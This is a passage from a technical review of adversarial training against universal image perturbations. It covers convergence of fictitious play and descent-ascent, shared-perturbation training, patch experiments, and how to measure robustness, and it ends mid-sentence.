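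The measured benefit of randomising is small so far. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 against per-input attacks with a budget of 8. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long for two networks as for one, and about twelve times as long for four.

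### Cycling when an equilibrium exists

Training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier whose worst perturbation is the same for every input in a class. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the perturbation budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary moves the two averages to −0.01 and 0.01. Retraining then makes the weight negative, the adversary reverses the shift, and the next round of retraining makes the weight positive again.

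This game does have an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The adversary shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes both averages zero, and the classifier ignores the feature. Alternating best responses do not reach this equilibrium because the adversary uses its whole budget on any feature with a nonzero weight.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 2,000 such features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They then put the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised it, which gave 70% clean and robust accuracy.

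On a task with handwritten zeros and ones, alternating training did about as well as the direct method when the model took one gradient step per round. Robust accuracy fell by 10% with two steps and by almost 20% with three. Fitting the newest perturbation more closely made the model less robust, which gives some support to the single small steps used in universal adversarial training (UAT).

### What alternating gradient steps guarantee

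Play can still cycle when the steps are small. Suppose the payoff is θδ, where θ and δ are single numbers and the equilibrium is at (0, 0). If both sides update at the same time with step size s, each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + s²), so play spirals outwards. If they take turns with a small step size, play circles the equilibrium without approaching it, although the average of the positions approaches zero.

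*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) shows that when the adversary's problem is concave, descent-ascent efficiently finds a stationary point of the worst-case loss, provided the two sides use suitably different step sizes. With equal step sizes, it can cycle or diverge.

Without concavity, most general results describe where the process could converge but don't establish whether it will. Both gradients are zero at any limit point of simultaneous or alternating updates, according to *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (2020). *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) finds that if the adversary's steps are much larger than the defender's, the stable limit points are local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. At such a point, no nearby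 δ gives a higher loss, but a distant one may.

Finding even a stationary pair can be very hard. Gradient descent makes progress because each step lowers a loss that is bounded below. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that descent-ascent has no comparable quantity, and that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard (as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general games). Their result holds when each side chooses from a hypercube, which is the shape of an ℓ∞ budget.

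Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) that any min-max algorithm that only evaluates the function and its gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension or in the inverse of the tolerance. For ordinary non-convex minimisation, the number grows only with the inverse square of the tolerance. Training a real image classifier may be much easier than the worst case.

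Extra assumptions restore some guarantees. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) recovers roughly the inverse-square rate for smooth functions that meet certain regularity conditions. But a stationary pair may be weak evidence of robustness. One of the paper's examples satisfies the conditions and has a stationary point where the loss is 0, although the adversary could raise it to 12.5 by choosing differently.

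None of these theorems covers UAT as Shafahi and colleagues ran it, so the case for it rests on its measured accuracy. Their sign steps are as large as the budget, which means entries of δ can keep jumping between their limits however long training lasts.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each side responds to the average of the other's past moves, not just the latest one. In the threshold game, the defender uses −0.6 until the adversary has played +1 more than three times as often as −1, and then switches. The adversary plays +1 as long as the defender has used −0.6 more than three times as often as +0.6. Both rules push the frequencies back towards the equilibrium mix of 3 to 1.

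Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game. The individual moves can keep switching forever. If there are many equilibria, the averages may not settle on one. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) showed this for a class of games.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium, measured by how much the two sides could gain in total by deviating, shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample with ten moves per side, in which the distance shrinks only like t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs games with a rate of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2. For k = 4, the game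 has 20 moves per side, and halving the distance takes 16 times as many rounds.

Robinson's theorem motivates using fictitious play with neural networks but doesn't guarantee that it converges, because the set of possible networks is infinite and neither side can compute an exact best response.

### One network for all stored perturbations

Pérolat and colleagues adapted fictitious play to universal perturbations. In round n of the exact version, the adversary looks for the δ that maximises the average loss of all earlier classifiers, while the defender trains a new classifier on the clean data and all earlier perturbations, with equal weights. The final defence picks one of the stored classifiers at random.

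Memory is the main obstacle. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) rejects methods that store every past strategy of both sides as prohibitive for medium and large datasets. A universal adversary's past is cheap to store, because each perturbation takes up no more room than one image. The past classifiers are the expensive part, so Pérolat and colleagues replaced them with a single network. Each round has two steps:

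1. Train the network for several thousand gradient steps on a weighted mixture of the clean data and all the stored perturbations.
2. Search for a new universal perturbation against the current network and add it to the store.

To derive the weights, let L₀ be the loss on clean data and Lⱼ the loss under the jth perturbation. In the exact version, classifier i would minimise Cᵢ = (L₀ + … + Lᵢ₋₁)/i, with C₀ = L₀. The single network replaces classifiers 0 to n, so it minimises the average of their objectives, (C₀ + … + Cₙ)/(n + 1). For n = 3 the objectives are L₀, L₀, (L₀ + L₁)/2 and (L₀ + L₁ + L₂)/3, so L₁ appears in two of them and L₂ in only one.

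In general, the jth perturbation has weight (1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)/(n + 1), and the clean data have weight (2 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/(n + 1).

| Round | Clean data | First perturbation | Newest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.8% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 35.7% | 17.5% | 0.9% |
| 45 | 11.7% | 7.4% | 0.05% |

Equal weights in round 10 would give each dataset 10%. The newest perturbation is usually the most relevant to the current network, but the network hardly trains on it. The heavy weight on old perturbations should at least help the network stay resistant to them.

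A single network also loses the benefit of mixing. In the threshold game, a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error of 0.25 at best, compared with 3/16 for the mixture. If the stored perturbations match the adversary's equilibrium mix, both thresholds have the same average error of 3/16, so training does not favour either. If training settles on +0.6, the adversary's next perturbation causes an error of 0.75.

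### The experiments of Pérolat and colleagues

The perturbation search is a form of projected gradient ascent. For each pixel, it averages the signs of the individual images' gradients, whereas UAT takes the sign of the average gradient. Every image therefore has equal weight at each pixel, so one badly misclassified image can't dominate the direction of a step, even without a cap on the loss.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
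|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Network | VGG-style | VGG-style | ResNet-50 |
| Training steps per round (batches of 256) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Search steps per round (batches of 100) | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

With these settings, each search processes about four fifths as many images as the training in the same round. Pérolat and colleagues considered it infeasible to run such a search for every training batch, and UAT avoids that computation.

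The experiments compared fictitious play with normal training and with per-input adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and PGD-perturbed images. Almost all the results are given as plots. On CIFAR-10, normal training had the highest clean accuracy, followed closely by fictitious play and then by per-input training. Fictitious play did best under universal perturbations, and per-input training gave no robustness to them. On CIFAR-100, with the smaller budget, fictitious play was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images.

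The failure of per-input training is surprising, since a network that resists every per-input perturbation of size 16 must also resist every universal one of that size. Either the baseline trained with a smaller budget, or it never became robust at size 16. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually large budget. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, per-input training with a budget of 8 protected networks well against universal attacks. The comparison at 16 is therefore weak evidence that fictitious play is better in general.

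The patch tests used a randomly placed circular patch that covered about 13% of the image on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet (diameters of 0.4 and 0.5 times the image width). Under attack, models trained with fictitious play were more accurate than normally trained models on both datasets, though their clean accuracy was slightly lower on CIFAR-100. Normal training was the only baseline, because the team knew of no earlier defence against adversarial patches.

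In all these experiments, accuracy under attack means accuracy under the most recent perturbation, which the adversary had just built against the current network. The network had not yet trained on it, so this is a fairer test than reusing stored perturbations. But it tests only one perturbation, found by the same search method that produced all the training perturbations. A search with different starting points or step sizes might find a much more damaging one, as Metzen and colleagues did when they started their patch attacks on UAT from pieces of real images. The test also doesn't show whether the final network still resists the perturbations from earlier rounds.

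Mummadi and colleagues suspect that defences built on collected perturbations overfit to a set that doesn't change during optimisation. Fictitious play does add perturbations to its set, but only once every several thousand training steps, and each new one starts with a very small weight. Mummadi and colleagues' own method later beat fictitious play in a direct comparison.

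## Does sharing a perturbation within small groups work better?

Shared adversarial training, the method that beat fictitious play, splits each batch of images into groups, finds one worst perturbation for each group, and trains the model on the perturbed images. Every batch gets new perturbations, so δ can't lag behind the weights as it may in UAT. At equal clean accuracy, the resulting networks mostly resist universal perturbations better than networks from ordinary adversarial training. The margin varies a lot between datasets, though, and it disappeared in a later test with patches.

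### How a batch becomes two perturbations

A batch of d images gives d/s groups of s images each. In their main CIFAR-10 runs, Mummadi and colleagues used d = 128 and s = 64, which gives two groups. Each group starts with a random perturbation within the budget, and the algorithm then repeats three operations four times:

1. Add each group's perturbation to its 64 images, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of all 128 images.
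2. Average the 64 gradients within each group.
3. Move each group's perturbation by ε/2 in the direction of the sign of its average gradient, and project it back into the budget.

The model then takes one descent step on σ times the loss on the perturbed images plus (1 − σ) times the loss on the clean ones. The adversary's loss is capped as described earlier, so one badly misclassified image can't determine the perturbation for the other 63.

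Setting s = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and s = 128 gives one perturbation for the whole batch. Computation hardly depends on s, because each step needs the gradients of all 128 images. Four attack steps and one parameter update take about five or six times as much computation as normal training, depending on how one counts the clean images. Benz and colleagues describe shared training as 20 times slower than normal training, which doesn't fit these settings.

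### Why the group risk lies between the other two

Let f_B(δ) be the average loss on a group B when every image in it receives δ. The group risk is

R_s = E[ max over δ of f_B(δ) ], where B is a random group of s examples.

Now take a group B of 2s examples and split it into halves B₁ and B₂. The average loss on B is the mean of the averages on the two halves, so

max f_B ≤ ½ (max f_B₁ + max f_B₂)

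An adversary that can choose a separate perturbation for each half of a group can always use the best joint perturbation on both. Averaging over random groups therefore gives R_2s ≤ R_s, with equality only if, for almost every group, a single δ is the adversary's best choice for both halves.

For the lower bound, fix any δ. The maximum of f_B is at least f_B(δ), and the average of f_B(δ) over random groups is simply the expected loss under δ. R_s is therefore at least the expected loss under every δ, including the worst one, which makes it at least the universal risk. For a batch of 128,

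per-input risk = R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ R₄ ≥ … ≥ R₁₂₈ ≥ universal risk

Minimising R₆₄ therefore minimises a tighter upper bound on the universal risk than ordinary adversarial training does. But the proof assumes that the adversary finds the worst perturbation for each group. If four gradient steps find a much weaker one, the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the universal risk.

How quickly the bound tightens depends on how far the same perturbation is harmful across inputs. The sign classifier with a budget of 1.5 and the regression model with residuals of ±1 and c = 0.5 are two examples. In the regression, the group risk is E[e²] + 2cE|ē| + c², where ē is the average residual in the group.

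| Group size | Sign classifier: error | Regression: loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-input) | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| All data (universal) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Three quarters of the classifier's inputs are vulnerable to the same downward push, so that push is usually the worst shared perturbation even for a group of eight. In the regression, different inputs are vulnerable to opposite pushes, whose effects cancel only on average, so the excess shrinks like 1/√s.

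The excess over the universal risk measures how much the perturbations overfit to their groups. Suppose a group of two contains only negatives. Its worst perturbation is δ = +1.5, which makes the classifier wrong on both, but the same δ causes an error of only 0.25 on the whole dataset. A perturbation for a small group can exploit what its few images share by chance, so a high loss on the group doesn't mean that the model is training against a strong universal perturbation. Larger groups reduce this overfitting, but they also give the model fewer perturbations to learn from. With groups of s = 64, one pass through 50,000 images yields about 780 perturbations, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes 50,000.

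### CIFAR-10

Mummadi and colleagues started from a ResNet20 with 93.25% clean accuracy and fine-tuned it for 65 passes through the data. For each of three group sizes, they trained 36 networks, one for each combination of nine training budgets from 2 to 26 and four values of σ. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that caused 75% error on 512 test images.

The original network reached 75% error at a perturbation size of 14.9. Training with perturbations shared within groups of 64 (s = 64) raised the size needed for that error to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 at a clean accuracy of 90%. Groups of eight did about as well as ordinary adversarial training. This is a little odd, because the team also reports from preliminary experiments that the benefit grows strongly while s is small and levels off beyond 64.

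The full results in the supplement by Mummadi and colleagues show where the benefit comes from. These are the runs with σ = 0.9, with clean accuracy first and the perturbation size needed for 75% error second:

| Training budget | Ordinary (s = 1) | s = 8 | s = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.5%, 32.9 | 92.3%, 26.4 | 93.2%, 22.2 |
| 8 | 83.0%, 50.6 | 88.6%, 40.3 | 91.4%, 32.9 |
| 18 | 72.9%, 63.3 | 81.6%, 47.8 | 87.4%, 46.1 |

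At the same training budget, ordinary training gives more universal robustness than sharing, as one would expect from a stronger adversary, but it lowers clean accuracy much more. Sharing therefore allows larger budgets for the same loss of accuracy. It doesn't always help, since in this table a shared run with budget 8 and an ordinary run with budget 2 reach nearly the same accuracy and robustness. But sharing does better when the best runs are compared at similar clean accuracy. Near 91.6%, the best shared network needs a perturbation of 38.1 and the best ordinary one 31.6. Near 92.1%, the figures are 29.6 and 28.1.

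Mummadi and colleagues put the typical gap at about 5. I would not read much into any single such comparison, because the measurements are noisy. For example, with σ = 0.5, ordinary training scored 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8 at budgets of 18, 22 and 26.

 

The largest figures also have limited meaning, because at the upper end of this range the perturbation hides the object completely and a person couldn't classify the picture either.

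Shared training took 189 seconds per pass through the data, the same as ordinary adversarial training. The fine-tuning defence of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 3,118 seconds and fictitious play took 3,840, and both gave less robustness at the same clean accuracy. Much of the time difference comes from the attack, because Mummadi and colleagues ran both older defences with the original decision-boundary algorithm, which Shafahi and colleagues found to be 13 times slower on average than gradient ascent.

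Mummadi and colleagues' version of fictitious play also differs from the original. It added a perturbation after every pass through the data instead of after 10,000 training steps, weighted all stored perturbations equally, and gave the perturbed images only a quarter of the loss. They acknowledge that they did not replicate the exact setup, though they report a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The result is decent evidence against their version and weaker evidence against fictitious play in general.

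### ImageNet and street scenes

For the ImageNet experiment, the team used 200 classes at full resolution and fine-tuned a wide residual network that had 77.57% clean accuracy. Training with groups of 32 raised the perturbation size needed for 75% error from 8.4 to 15.0, with almost no loss of accuracy. The required size reached 25.64 at a clean accuracy of 72.74%.

Ordinary adversarial training came close to this. One of its networks needed a perturbation of 23.9 at 71.84% accuracy, and the two methods were about level around 75% accuracy. The gap is clearer at larger perturbations. Each method produced a network that needed a perturbation of 28.9, but clean accuracy was 70.0% with shared perturbations and 66.7% with ordinary adversarial training.

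The largest gap is on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) showed that one perturbation can make such a model output a fixed scene chosen by the attacker, whatever the input image. Mummadi and colleagues used this attack and counted it as successful when 95% of the pixel labels matched the attacker's scene. They chose one ordinary and one shared network that performed about equally well on clean images.

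| Smallest successful perturbation found | Undefended | Ordinary | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-input | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Every figure is an upper bound on resistance, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. Shared training nearly doubles the resistance to universal perturbations but roughly halves the resistance to per-input ones. It also protected against a targeted attack, although it used only untargeted perturbations.

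Besides sharing, the two networks differ in budget and σ. The ordinary one was trained with a budget of 8 and σ = 0.5, and the shared one with a budget of 30, σ = 0.7 and groups of five. Matching them on clean performance is reasonable, since that is what a user gives up for robustness, but the comparison uses only one pair of networks and 16 test images.

### A harder test with patches

Metzen, who also worked on shared training, and colleagues later included it in their Tiny ImageNet experiments with universal patches. The network trained this way had 58% accuracy on clean images and 6% under the strongest attack. Ordinary training against patches also gave 6%, slightly less than UAT. Each group was a whole batch of 128 images, so the bound should have been fairly tight if the search had found the worst patches.

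Metzen and colleagues think that sharing a perturbation within small groups did not work better. Shared training starts from random noise in every batch and takes only a few steps, which may be too few to build a strong patch. Meta adversarial training instead starts from patches improved on earlier batches, and the model trained this way kept most of its accuracy.

A poorly tuned attack could easily have made the network trained with shared perturbations look robust, because with random starting points only a few combinations of step size and momentum strongly reduced its accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues used one step-size schedule per dataset, so their figures may be too favourable. Running the same tuned attacks with additive perturbations would check this, but Metzen and colleagues found no stable settings for shared training in that experiment. They expected shared training to do slightly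 better than ordinary training.

### Why universal and per-input robustness come apart

Mummadi and colleagues explain the Cityscapes result by what each adversary can do to an image. A per-input perturbation can add structure from the attacker's scene and also erase existing structure, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't reliably erase edges, because they are in different places in different images, so it has to add stronger patterns instead. A perturbation shared by many images has much the same limitation. Shared training would then make the model robust to added structure but leave it vulnerable to erasure.

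The part about added structure has good independent support, such as the bird and cat fragments that Park and colleagues found in universal perturbations. Their experiment with group sizes also fits, since increasing the size from eight to 32 made the perturbations lose much of the signal that helps a new network generalise. This may be why Mummadi and colleagues gained so little from groups of eight and more from groups of 64. However, the datasets and budgets differ, and the CIFAR-10 runs include no group size in between.

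Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, turned each layer's activations into a probability distribution and computed its entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate. In early layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In deep layers, the entropy for perturbed images was abnormally low and close to that for the perturbation alone, as if the original image no longer had any effect.

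Their defence uses this directly. For each clean image, it searches for a small change that lowers the entropy of a hidden layer, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly, without ever computing a universal perturbation. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. If training against dominant features is enough to stop most of these attacks, the attacks probably work by adding structure.

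The claim about erasure is much less secure. The direct evidence for it is an illustration of one street scene. A simpler account also predicts the trade-off. Ordinary adversarial training improves per-input robustness but lowers clean accuracy, while shared training uses the same loss of accuracy to resist larger universal perturbations. The CIFAR-10 networks of Shafahi and colleagues show the same pattern without any groups, since UAT protected better than PGD training against universal attacks and much worse against per-input ones.

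One could distinguish the two accounts by taking a network trained on shared perturbations and attacking it with two kinds of per-input perturbation, one that can only add structure and one that can only weaken it. If the erasure account is right, the network should resist the first kind and fail on the second. Nobody seems to have run this test.

### Does ordinary adversarial training protect at all?

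Mummadi and colleagues call ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, but Pérolat and colleagues found that it gave no robustness to them on CIFAR-10. Their experiments differ in several ways, which may explain the disagreement.

| | Pérolat and colleagues | Mummadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size in the test | 16 | Whatever causes 75% error |
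| Network | VGG-style, 11 convolutional layers | ResNet20 |
| Weight on perturbed images | 50% | 30% to 90% |
| Attack steps | 20,000 | 200 for each size tried |
| Images per attack step | 100 | 16 |

The loss weighting can't explain the conflict, because Mummadi and colleagues also tried equal weights, and all nine networks trained that way reached 75% error only when the perturbation was above 30.

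The training budget is a more likely explanation. Pérolat and colleagues followed the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, who used a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. If Pérolat and colleagues kept that budget, they tested the network on perturbations twice as large as it had trained for, and per-input robustness at one size guarantees nothing at twice that size. But the difference in size doesn't explain the result by itself, because in the experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, it took a perturbation of at least 28 to fool even networks trained with a budget of 2.

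That leaves the attack and the architecture. The attack of Pérolat and colleagues processed two million images, with repeats, while that of Mummadi and colleagues processed 3,200 for each perturbation size tried. The smaller attack also looks weak because it needed a perturbation of 14.9 to bring an undefended network down to 25% accuracy, while the attacks of Shafahi and colleagues and of Benz and colleagues both did more damage at a size of 8. These were different networks, and Mummadi and colleagues also trained with softened labels, which can make gradients less useful to an attacker. Still, their CIFAR-10 figures are probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two. The ranking of the methods may be more reliable than the figures themselves.

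Architecture is harder to rule out, since the other CIFAR-10 successes all come from residual networks. But ordinary training helped on Cityscapes, where the model, FCN-8, is normally built on VGG.

Most likely, ordinary adversarial training protects well up to about the budget used in training, and beyond that its protection depends on how hard the attacker searches. The evidence at a budget of 8 is consistent. Universal attacks lowered the accuracy of Benz and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 only from 83.8% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 56.2% to 54.7% on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 20 on Tiny ImageNet, the tuned attacks of Metzen and colleagues more than halved the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network, though it still did far better than an undefended one. Running the 20,000-step attack on the ResNet20 networks would show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to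 the attack.

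## Which number should count as expected robustness?

The saddle-point objective scores a model by its expected loss under the worst universal perturbation, but published experiments rarely report this loss. Pérolat and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed budget, while Mummadi and colleagues measured the perturbation size that causes 75% error. This difference is one reason their results are hard to reconcile. Other papers measure how many predictions change, or how often an attack still works after a random transformation. These measures can rank the same models in different orders.

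### Six candidates

Let f(x) be the label that the model predicts for x, and let e(δ, r) be the error rate under the perturbation δ when the random draw is r:

e(δ, r) = P[ f(A(x, δ, r)) ≠ y ], with (x, y) ∼ D

| Measure | Formula | Averages over | Maximises over | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal risk | max E[L(θ, A(x, δ, r), y)] | Data and r | δ | How many predictions are wrong |
| Universal accuracy | 1 − max Eᵣ[e(δ, r)] | Data and r | δ | Which inputs fail, and how confidently |
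| Fooling ratio | max P[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] | Data | δ | Whether the original prediction was right |
| Smallest budget for error q | Smallest ε with max Eᵣ[e(δ, r)] > q | Data and r | δ, at each ε | Error at every other level |
| Average error over transformations | Eᵣ[e(δ, r)] | Data and r | Nothing | How error varies between draws |
| Threshold probability | Pᵣ[e(δ, r) > γ] | Data, then counts draws | Nothing | How far error is from γ |

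The last two rows are scores for a single perturbation. A model's score is the maximum over δ, and for the average error this maximum is one minus the universal accuracy.

Universal accuracy can hide a very uneven distribution of errors. In the sign-classifier example, the threshold of −0.6 gives 75% universal accuracy, but the worst perturbation makes the model misclassify every negative input.

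### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation corrects ten of the wrong predictions and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises to 90%, but the fooling ratio is 10% because it counts every changed prediction, including corrections. Shafahi and colleagues say the fooling ratio has become uncommon because of this defect.

Let b be the share of images whose labels change from right to wrong, c the share that change from wrong to right, and w the share that change from one wrong label to another. The fooling ratio is b + c + w, while accuracy changes by c − b. The original study of universal perturbations reported a fooling ratio of 84.0% for ResNet-152, and Shafahi and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 76.8% for the same architecture. If the networks in the two papers were about equally accurate, at least seven of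 the 84 percentage points came from images that the network already misclassified.

The choice of comparison label also matters in theory. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack. Depending on the definition, the model's prediction on the perturbed input must differ from its prediction on the original input, the original input's true label, or the perturbed input's true label. The three definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label.

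Their main example uses rules that answer "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule checks four bits, and the learned rule checks those four and 96 others. On a random input, about half of the 100 bits are 0, so an attacker must flip about 50 of them to change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes". But flipping about two bits usually makes the learned rule's answer wrong, because once the four bits in the true rule are all 1, the true answer is "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". The learned rule is therefore very robust by the first definition but fragile by the third.

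The fooling ratio uses the first definition and universal accuracy the second. The second and third definitions rarely differ for faint perturbations, but they can differ when a perturbation is large enough to hide the object. In that case, a prediction that leaves out the object may be correct for the perturbed image.

### Loss and error rate can disagree

Expected loss and accuracy can rank the same two models differently. Suppose two models classify ten images in a two-class task, each under its own worst perturbation. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 on the two images it gets wrong and 0.99 on the eight it gets right. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 on the six images it gets wrong and 0.7 on the four it gets right. Model B has the lower average loss, 0.87 compared with 1.85 for model A, but its error rate is 60%, compared with 20% for model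 A.

Capping each loss at −log 0.2, as Mummadi and colleagues do for their adversary, lowers A's average to 0.33 and leaves B's unchanged, so the two rankings agree. The cap won't always make the rankings agree, because loss still depends on confidence. For example, doubling all of a network's class scores doesn't change its predictions, but it raises the loss on most wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.

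Low loss guarantees low error. When a prediction is wrong, the model gives some other label at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the expected loss divided by 0.69. This holds for every δ, so a universal risk of 0.1 implies a universal accuracy of at least 85%. High loss does not guarantee high error, as model A shows. Expected loss is therefore reasonable to minimise in training, but a poor measure for comparing finished models.

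### One budget or the whole curve

*RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for per-input attacks, plots the share of successful attacks against the size of the distortion. A score at a fixed budget is one point on that curve. The same curve can be drawn for universal perturbations by using the worst δ at each budget. Universal accuracy is then given by the error at a chosen budget, and the smallest-budget measure is the budget at which the error reaches a chosen level.

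The two measures can rank two models differently if the models' error curves cross. Suppose model A has 10% error at a budget of 8 and 80% at 16, while model B has 30% and 60%. Model A is more accurate at 8, but it reaches 75% error at a smaller budget than B. Someone who can tolerate 15% error would learn little from the budget at which error reaches 75%. On ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the image has 90% error, so a model at 75% is close to useless.

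Mummadi and colleagues' ranking of training methods on CIFAR-10 stayed the same under a second measure. They also attacked the networks with the older decision-boundary algorithm at a fixed perturbation size of 20 and compared accuracies. Training with groups of 64 again beat ordinary adversarial training and their version of fictitious play.

The smallest budget is harder to estimate than accuracy at one budget, because the attacker has to search over sizes as well as perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues used ten steps of binary search between 0 and 255. The search moves to smaller sizes after the attack succeeds and to larger sizes after it fails. One unlucky failure therefore rules out all the smaller sizes, even if a damaging perturbation exists at one of them. This may explain some of the noise in their results.

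An older measure averages distances instead of errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define robustness as the average length of the shortest perturbation that changes each input's predicted label. This is an expected value in the literal sense, but it has three drawbacks here:

- It ignores the true labels, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust.
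- A few distant inputs can dominate it. If half the inputs are 0.1 from the decision boundary and half are 9.9 from it, the average is 5, although a per-input attacker with a budget of 1 fools half of them.
- Each input has its own shortest perturbation, so the average doesn't show whether one perturbation works on many inputs.

### Averages and thresholds over random transformations

When chance changes the perturbation before it reaches the model, there is a further choice between averaging over the draws and counting the bad ones. Xu and Singh do both. Let s(δ) be the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under δ, and let r(δ) be the perturbation after a random transformation. Their robust universal success rate is

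Pᵣ[ s(r(δ)) > γ and ‖r(δ)‖ < ε ]

This is the threshold measure described earlier. The optimisation problem, however, averages success over the transformations. The search algorithm follows the gradient of the average loss and uses the threshold rate to decide when to stop. The success rate s is itself a fooling ratio, so corrected predictions count as successes here too.

Two cases show what the choice changes. In one, the error is 0.4 after every transformation. In the other, it is 0.8 after half of them and 0 after the rest.

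| | Average error | Chance of exceeding 0.3 | Chance of exceeding 0.5 | Average over the worst tenth of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 or 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The averages are equal, but the second case looks worse for the defender at a threshold of 0.5, and the first looks worse at a threshold of 0.3.

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use in training. For the worst share ρ of draws it equals

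min over α of { α + Eᵣ[max(e − α, 0)]/ρ }

When ρ = 1, this is the plain average, and as ρ approaches 0, it approaches the worst draw. Unlike the threshold probability, it reflects how bad the bad draws are.

Plotting the chance that the error exceeds γ, for every γ from 0 to 1, avoids choosing a single threshold. The area under this curve is the average error. In the first case the curve is 1 up to γ = 0.4, and in the second it is 0.5 up to γ = 0.8, so both areas are 0.4. Xu and Singh publish such plots for success rates, which are more informative than their headline figures.

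The headline is that their perturbations are up to 23% more robust than those of the best baseline. It comes from the threshold measure with γ = 0.6. These are the results on ImageNet, with random rotations of up to 20 degrees:

| Attack | Share of draws with success above 60% | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard universal perturbation | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Gradient baseline, trained on random rotations | 69.9% | 71.5% |
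| Xu and Singh's method | 93.2% | 81.3% |

The lead over the gradient baseline is 23 points on one measure and 10 on the other. It also depends on γ. On CIFAR-10 with slight rotation and shearing, the lead rose from 2.9 points at γ = 0.5 to 7.8 at 0.6 and 20.4 at 0.7.

A low threshold rate can make a defence look stronger than it is. In a preliminary experiment, Xu and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 network against a version of their attack. The robust success rate was 0.4% and clean accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 0.2% and 83.5% for ordinary adversarial training, which took four times as long. This suggests that training against randomly transformed universal perturbations reduces clean accuracy less. But if γ was 0.6 here too, a perturbation that changed 59% of predictions after every transformation would have had a robust success rate of 0%. The average success rate, or plain accuracy under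 attack, would show how much protection the network had.

### Counting inputs or counting draws

Robey and colleagues also use a threshold, but they apply it to inputs instead of transformations. Their quantile accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under at least a proportion 1 − ρ of random perturbations:

Pₓ[ Pᵣ(correct) ≥ 1 − ρ ]

Xu and Singh average over inputs first and then count draws. Robey and colleagues average over draws first and then count inputs. Three models, each with an average error of 0.5, show the difference:

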